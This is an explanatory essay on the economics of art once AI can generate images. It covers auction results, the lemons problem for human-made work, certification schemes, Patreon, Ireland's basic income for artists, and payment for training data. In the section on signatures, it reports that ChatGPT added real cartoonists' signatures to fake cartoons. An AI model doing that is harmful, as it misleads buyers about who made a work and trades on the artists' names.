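The auction market recovered strongly in 2026. Christie's, Sotheby's and Phillips took $9.4 billion in the first half of the year, and the market analyst Anders Petterson told Reyburn that older Impressionist and modern art had driven most of the recovery. By 20 November, the three houses had sold about 1,860 lots for more than $2.1 billion in that month's New York sales, according to Brady's *A spate of auction records can’t conceal a soft market* (2026). Van Gogh's *Chestnut trees in blossom* set a record for the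 artist at $190.4 million with fees, but the winning bid of $165 million was below the estimate of around $180 million. A Monet about the size of a playing card sold for nearly $7 million, many times its estimate, according to Artdaily's *Christie's New York Marquee Week Live sales total $967.2 million* (2026).

The November results for newer art were mixed. Tully (2026) reports in *Christie’s tepid 21st-century sale caps week of blockbuster auctions in New York* that Christie's sale of 21st-century art raised $117.7 million before fees, short of its low estimate of $126 million. That was less than in May but 18 per cent more than a year earlier. Artdaily's *Sotheby's sales of contemporary art realize $378.7M in one evening* (2026) reports that Sotheby's contemporary evening sales raised $378.7 million, more than double the November 2025 total.

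Sotheby's result is less of a boost for living artists than it looks. About 60 per cent of the money came from a few large private collections, and the three most expensive works were by Roy Lichtenstein, Willem de Kooning and Joan Mitchell, who are all dead. But some living artists set new records, including Yayoi Kusama, Jonas Wood, Firelei Báez and Tomma Abts (Porterfield, 2026, *Yayoi Kusama sets $15m record as Sotheby’s opens New York mega-sales*).

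Collectors have one practical reason to prefer a Van Gogh. Nobody needs to ask whether he used AI.

### Lemons

Buyers who want human-made work have to be able to identify it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the American word for a bad used car, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell what they are getting.

Suppose a human-made picture costs an artist 100 euros in time and materials and is worth 150 to buyers. A generated picture costs almost nothing and is worth 30 to them. If buyers can't tell which is which and half the pictures on sale are human-made, a picture is worth 90 euros on average, and buyers won't pay more. The artists would lose 10 euros on every picture, so they stop selling. Once buyers realise that only generated pictures are left, the price falls to 30. Buyers no longer pay a premium for human-made work, although they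 would still pay 150 euros for a picture they knew a person had made.

With these figures, the artists can stay in business only if at least 7 in every 12 pictures are human-made. Sellers of generated pictures can add more at almost no cost, so the human-made share will probably fall below that level. This assumes that buyers know roughly how common generated pictures are. Buyers who underestimate how common they are, like the listeners who didn't know they had AI music in their playlists, will keep paying the higher price for a while, though some of their money will go to sellers of generated work.

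A signature is no longer much help in telling whether a person made a picture. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. Forgers have always copied signatures, but here the software added them to pictures that people may have made for fun.

### Certificates

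Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep such markets working. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors promise that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling corrections, and the guild can take legal action against anyone who misuses the mark. The scheme relies mainly on the author's word. Cameras and editing software can also attach a signed record of how a file was made, but anyone can remove the record or use such a camera to photograph a generated picture.

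Suppose a false claim of human authorship raises the price of a generated picture from 30 euros to 150, and inspectors catch one false claim in ten before the sale. The seller gains 120 euros nine times out of ten, or 108 euros on average before any penalty. Cheating therefore pays unless getting caught costs more than 1,080 euros. A painter with a long career has far more than that to lose, but an anonymous online seller can open a new account.

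Certification may therefore be most convincing for established artists, who need it least. A newcomer could film herself at work or invite buyers to her studio, but that takes time and makes little sense for a picture that sells for 30 euros.

Any certificate also needs a definition of human-made. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, points out that the stock-photo company iStock promises that its library is always free of AI but encourages customers to alter the photos with its own AI tools. The promise covers only the photo as the company supplies it, so someone who sees an altered photo in an advertisement can't tell from the promise whether AI was used. A definition that ruled out all use of AI would exclude many working artists, but a looser one would let in pictures that some buyers meant to avoid.

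### Paying people to repaint AI images

Some people generate images, music or designs with AI and then pay professionals to remake them, according to TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* (December 2026). Some of them are already happy with the AI version but still want a person to be involved in making it. One company, Art & See, offers to turn generated images into physical art. The article connects the demand for human remakes with "human washing", a term for brands that trade on the appeal of human craft, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI.

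These customers seem to pay a premium for human work, since they could have kept the generated image for almost nothing. But a painted canvas also has texture and physical presence that a file lacks, so a fair comparison would be with a robot's painting of the same image, like the one Reben showed at Christie's. Customers may also feel that the picture is their own because they wrote the prompt, much as the amateurs in the origami experiment overvalued what they had folded.

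Repainting partly avoids the lemons problem, because the customer hires the painter and can ask to see the work in progress. But the painter's income is less secure. The customer has already chosen the composition and may not care who paints it, so any competent painter can compete for the job. The price should then stay close to the going rate for a painter's time, as Ricardo would have predicted for work that others can supply.

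## Who pays for new art when imitations are nearly free?

People who hire a painter to copy a generated image onto canvas pay for the painter's time. They don't pay the artists whose styles the image generator learned to imitate, and it isn't obvious who will pay for new styles.

Suppose an illustrator could spend a year developing a new way of drawing the sea, giving up 30,000 euros in earnings. If 10,000 people would each get 10 euros' worth of enjoyment from pictures in this style, the total benefit would be 100,000 euros, and the year would be well spent. But once she posts a few examples, anyone can generate similar pictures for a cent each, since copyright doesn't cover her style. If she foresees this, she won't spend the year on it.

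Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A style of drawing meets both conditions, while a seat at a concert meets neither. People are tempted to free ride on public goods, enjoying them while leaving others to pay. If each of the 10,000 people gave the illustrator 3 euros, she would cover her costs and everyone would be 7 euros better off. But each of them can enjoy the style without paying, and one person's contribution is unlikely to decide whether she goes ahead. If most people reason this way, she won't raise enough money and the new style won't be developed.

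As Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Market Design for AI*, copyright reduces free riding by giving creators a temporary monopoly, but that monopoly makes their work harder for others to use. Extending copyright to styles would help the illustrator, but under such a rule the painters who took up Van Goyen's quick way of painting would have needed his permission.

### Paying a person every month

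On Patreon, the largest subscription service of this kind, people pay an artist a few dollars a month, usually in return for extras such as early access or unpublished work. These extras give people some reason to pay rather than free-ride. The arrangement resembles Mantegna's salary from the ruler of Mantua, except that hundreds of patrons share the expense. Although a generator can imitate an artist's existing work, subscribers are also paying for new work and a connection with the artist.

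Patreon has paid out more than $10 billion since 2013 (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings in Patreon’s Founders to Build a Creator Business* (2026)). More than 300,000 people together earn billions of dollars a year through it (Hypebot's *Patreon’s Direct-to-Fan Business Is Growing. Its Workforce Is Shrinking* (2026)).

Most creators on Patreon earn very little there. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, used Patreon earnings data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, leaving out anyone who made $10 or less that month. Among creators with no linked social media account, the median was $57 a month and the mean was $278. Three-quarters made $154 or less, while the top earner made $211,321. Some of these figures are estimates, because creators can hide their earnings and the successful ones often do. Many also have other income, such as advertising.

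Above a fairly low threshold, the earnings roughly follow a power law, in which the density of people earning *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). A lower α means more inequality. In 2024, α was about 1.8 for creators who relied on YouTube and 2.24 for those with only a Patreon page. At these values, about 1 in 6 of the people in the first group who earn at least a given amount earn at least ten times that amount, compared with about 1 in 17 in the second. Strauss and colleagues think recommendation algorithms are largely responsible, because they direct attention to people who already have a lot of it. That is plausible, but other processes can also produce power laws.

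Patreon does little to help people discover new artists, so these artists have to find an audience on sites like Pixiv, where they already compete with machine-made pictures for attention. Subscriptions are also little help to the illustrator during her year of experiments unless she already has a following.

Artists also depend on the company that runs the service. In July 2026, Patreon laid off 93 people, a fifth of its staff, although its business was growing. Two months later, OpenAI hired one of Patreon's founders to lead a new division building products for creators.

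### Ireland's basic income for artists

Governments can overcome free riding by making everyone contribute through taxes. From August 2022 to February 2026, Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, whatever they produced. It chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and followed about 1,000 others as a control group, as Baker (2026) reports in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*.

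After two years, artists receiving a basic income spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. They spent 3.5 fewer hours on work outside the arts and had completed 3.9 more pieces in the previous six months (Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025)). The other 7.5 hours must have come from elsewhere, perhaps leisure or housework. An earlier evaluation found a gain of almost eight hours, of which only about 3.5 went on making work. The rest included research, training and administration.

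The state therefore paid about €30 for each extra hour of creative practice, or roughly €2,200 for each extra piece. A "piece" could be a poem or a mural, so the cost per piece is hard to interpret. The artists also reported their own hours and knew that the government was deciding whether to continue the scheme.

The payment had no effect on the price of commissions. It also did not make recipients less likely to do unpaid work in the arts, which is surprising because they could better afford to refuse it.

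The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports a cost-benefit analysis of the pilot, which paid artists €325 a week. The consultancy Alma Economics estimated that society got back €1.39 for every euro spent. The net cost was about €72 million, after tax revenue and savings on welfare payments. Almost €80 million of the benefits was the estimated value of the recipients' improved wellbeing. Without the wellbeing benefit, the return would have been about 28 cents per euro. People in other jobs would presumably also feel better with an extra €325 a week, so this benefit is a weak argument for paying artists in particular.

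The analysis used estimates of willingness to pay for cultural activities to value the benefit to audiences at €16.9 million over three years. This is about €2,800 a year for each recipient, a sixth of the €16,900 that each was paid annually. But an estimate that covers only the years of the pilot would miss much of the value of a new style, such as its use by other artists decades later.

Recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by over €500, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They also spent €333 a month more on their art, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*. If that spending came out of the extra income, they made about €110 a month less from all their work than they would have without the scheme, and in effect used part of the payment to cover the difference so they could spend more time on art.

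A programme in New York State had a similar but smaller effect. Artists who received $1,000 a month for 18 months spent 3.9 more hours a week on arts work and 2.4 fewer hours on other work than comparable artists (Common Ground, *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*). This fits the work-preference model, in which artists take other jobs mainly to support their art and cut back on them when they can afford to.

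Ireland has made its scheme permanent, although each artist's place lasts only three years. According to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026), the new scheme again offers 2,000 artists €325 a week, and recipients must sit out the following three-year cycle. More than 10,000 people applied, but by 4 December 2026 the government had selected only 1,247. It will choose the rest after settling the remaining appeals, so some artists will wait until 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). The 2027 budget includes €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, 2026).

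### What AI companies pay for training material

AI companies could pay the artists whose work they use to train their models, but US courts have not clearly established whether they must. Dai and colleagues describe two rulings from 2025. One judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not on books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Another ruled in favour of Meta, which had also used pirated books, but said better evidence from the authors could have changed the result.

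In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and the court gave its preliminary approval that month. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. Authors often have to share this payment with their publishers. The amount reflected the damages Anthropic risked for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training material. The settlement didn't license future training.

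Some companies buy licences instead. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year training licence. Universal Music and Warner Music settled lawsuits against AI music companies in late 2025 and agreed to license recordings for new services. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most music licences are flat fees for a whole catalogue or genre. Such fees don't rise with the AI company's revenue or reflect differences in how much each musician's work contributes.

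The image library Shutterstock shares its licensing revenue among contributors in proportion to how many pictures they supplied. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that paying contributors by volume can encourage people to submit large numbers of generated pictures, unless the company can detect them.

A levy would make AI companies pay into a common fund, much as buyers of copying devices do in many European countries. The European Union has also considered a statutory licence, which would allow training without individual permission in return for payment. Either could bring money to independent artists with whom no company would bother to negotiate, but each artist may receive little. A 5 per cent levy on the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on AI tools in 2025 would have raised $710 million, or $71 each if divided equally among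 10 million artists, writers and musicians.

### Paying musicians by contribution

Zhang and colleagues propose paying musicians partly according to how much their recordings contribute to a model's output. Each musician would get a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue attributed to her catalogue. The royalty rate depends on how reliable the attribution is:

ρ = *I* / α

Here ρ is the royalty rate, limited to between 0 and 1. *I* measures how well the estimated contribution tracks the true one, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect estimate. α measures how much the musician dislikes unpredictable income, and is unrelated to the α in the power law. If α is 2, the royalty rate is 40 per cent when *I* is 0.8 but 5 per cent when *I* is 0.1, in which case the fixed fee provides most of the musician's pay.

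To test the idea, the researchers removed whole catalogues from a music generator's training data and compared the effect with estimates from two faster methods. The two methods ranked musicians similarly, but their scores could differ by orders of magnitude. For 6 of the 22 catalogues, one method's estimates tended to fall as the true contribution rose. With estimates this noisy, a fixed fee was best for nearly everyone.

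Better measurement alone would not get musicians a royalty. In the model, a company that cares only about profit always offers a musician the lowest fixed fee she will accept. That fee depends on what she could earn without the deal, so it falls as AI music gets better at replacing hers. If she makes 1,000 euros a month on her own, she won't accept less. But if a generator trained on other people's music cuts that income to 600 euros, she will accept 600.

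### One dominant buyer

Dai and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about strong copyright. They conclude that even if companies had to buy every work they trained on, a dominant buyer would pay too little.

Suppose that each new picture is worth 60 euros to an AI company, and that the first costs an illustrator 10 euros to make, the second 20, the third 30, and so on. She should make six, since the sixth costs exactly what it is worth. But suppose she has no other buyer and the company pays the same price for each picture. At 50 euros, it gets five pictures and makes a total profit of 50 euros. At 30 euros, it gets only three pictures but makes 90 euros, so it pays 30.

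In the model in *Market Design for AI*, this underpayment falls hardest on the most original artists, because the AI company prefers material representative of what many people make. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". Scarcity raises the price in most markets, as it does for Ricardo's rare pictures, but an AI company may have little use for a picture that resembles nothing else, even if the public would benefit from it. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how large the penalty is in practice.

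Dai and colleagues suggest an intermediary that would bargain for all the artists together and divide the money according to how much each one's work benefits society. Collective bargaining should help against a dominant buyer. But their solution requires the intermediary to know each artist's contribution, and the experiments with music generators suggest that nobody can yet reliably measure even the narrower contribution to a model's output.

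### Labour, output or rights

| Way of paying | What the payment depends on | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Patreon subscription | Supporters who want the artist to continue | Labour, plus some output |
| Ireland's basic income | Eligibility and a lottery | Labour |
| Shutterstock's fund | Number of pictures supplied | Output and rights |
| Flat training licence | Owning rights the company wants | Rights |
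| Piracy settlement | Owning rights the company may have infringed | Rights |
| Royalty by contribution | Estimated effect on the model's output | Rights, priced by their use |

Ireland's scheme could support the illustrator while she develops her way of drawing the sea, because it pays before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. Payments for rights usually come later, and she has no legal right to the style. She could refuse to license her pictures for training, but a company might still learn her style from other people's imitations.

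### The case against special support

One objection is that art needs less support now that the tools are cheap. Customers in China, for example, bought far more anime pictures once software had made them cheap. Supporters of public funding can reply that these customers got more pictures in existing styles, and that somebody still has to develop new ones. Dai and colleagues warn that good models may make human work more uniform as artists come to rely on them, which would eventually make the models worse too. So far, though, there is little evidence that new work is declining. On Amazon, the output of established authors writing without AI has been stable.

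People also make a lot of art without pay, as Darger did in the evenings after work. The Irish results suggest that many would make more if they had the money to spend time on it. Without support, people with savings or rich relatives can take more risks than others. But a subsidy is justified as payment for a public good only if it leads to work that other people value, and counting extra pieces cannot establish that.

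A third objection is that funders pick favourites, as the juries of the Paris Salon did. Ireland avoids this by choosing artists "by lottery with no qualitative assessment", according to The Irish Times' *Why not everyone is happy with Ireland’s guaranteed income for artists scheme*. But officials still decide who counts as a professional artist, and some rejected applicants called the officials' decisions baffling. A lottery is also as likely to fund bad artists as good ones. Only 14 per cent of responses to a public consultation favoured random selection, while 47 per cent favoured economic need and 37.5 per cent favoured merit.

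King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help* reports that critics ask why artists should get money that other workers need just as much. Choosing which artists to fund by need would not answer that objection. A partial answer is that art is a public good, since a new song can benefit people who never pay for it. But the same is true of other work that is easy to copy, such as free software, and it is no reason to pay for art that would have been made anyway.
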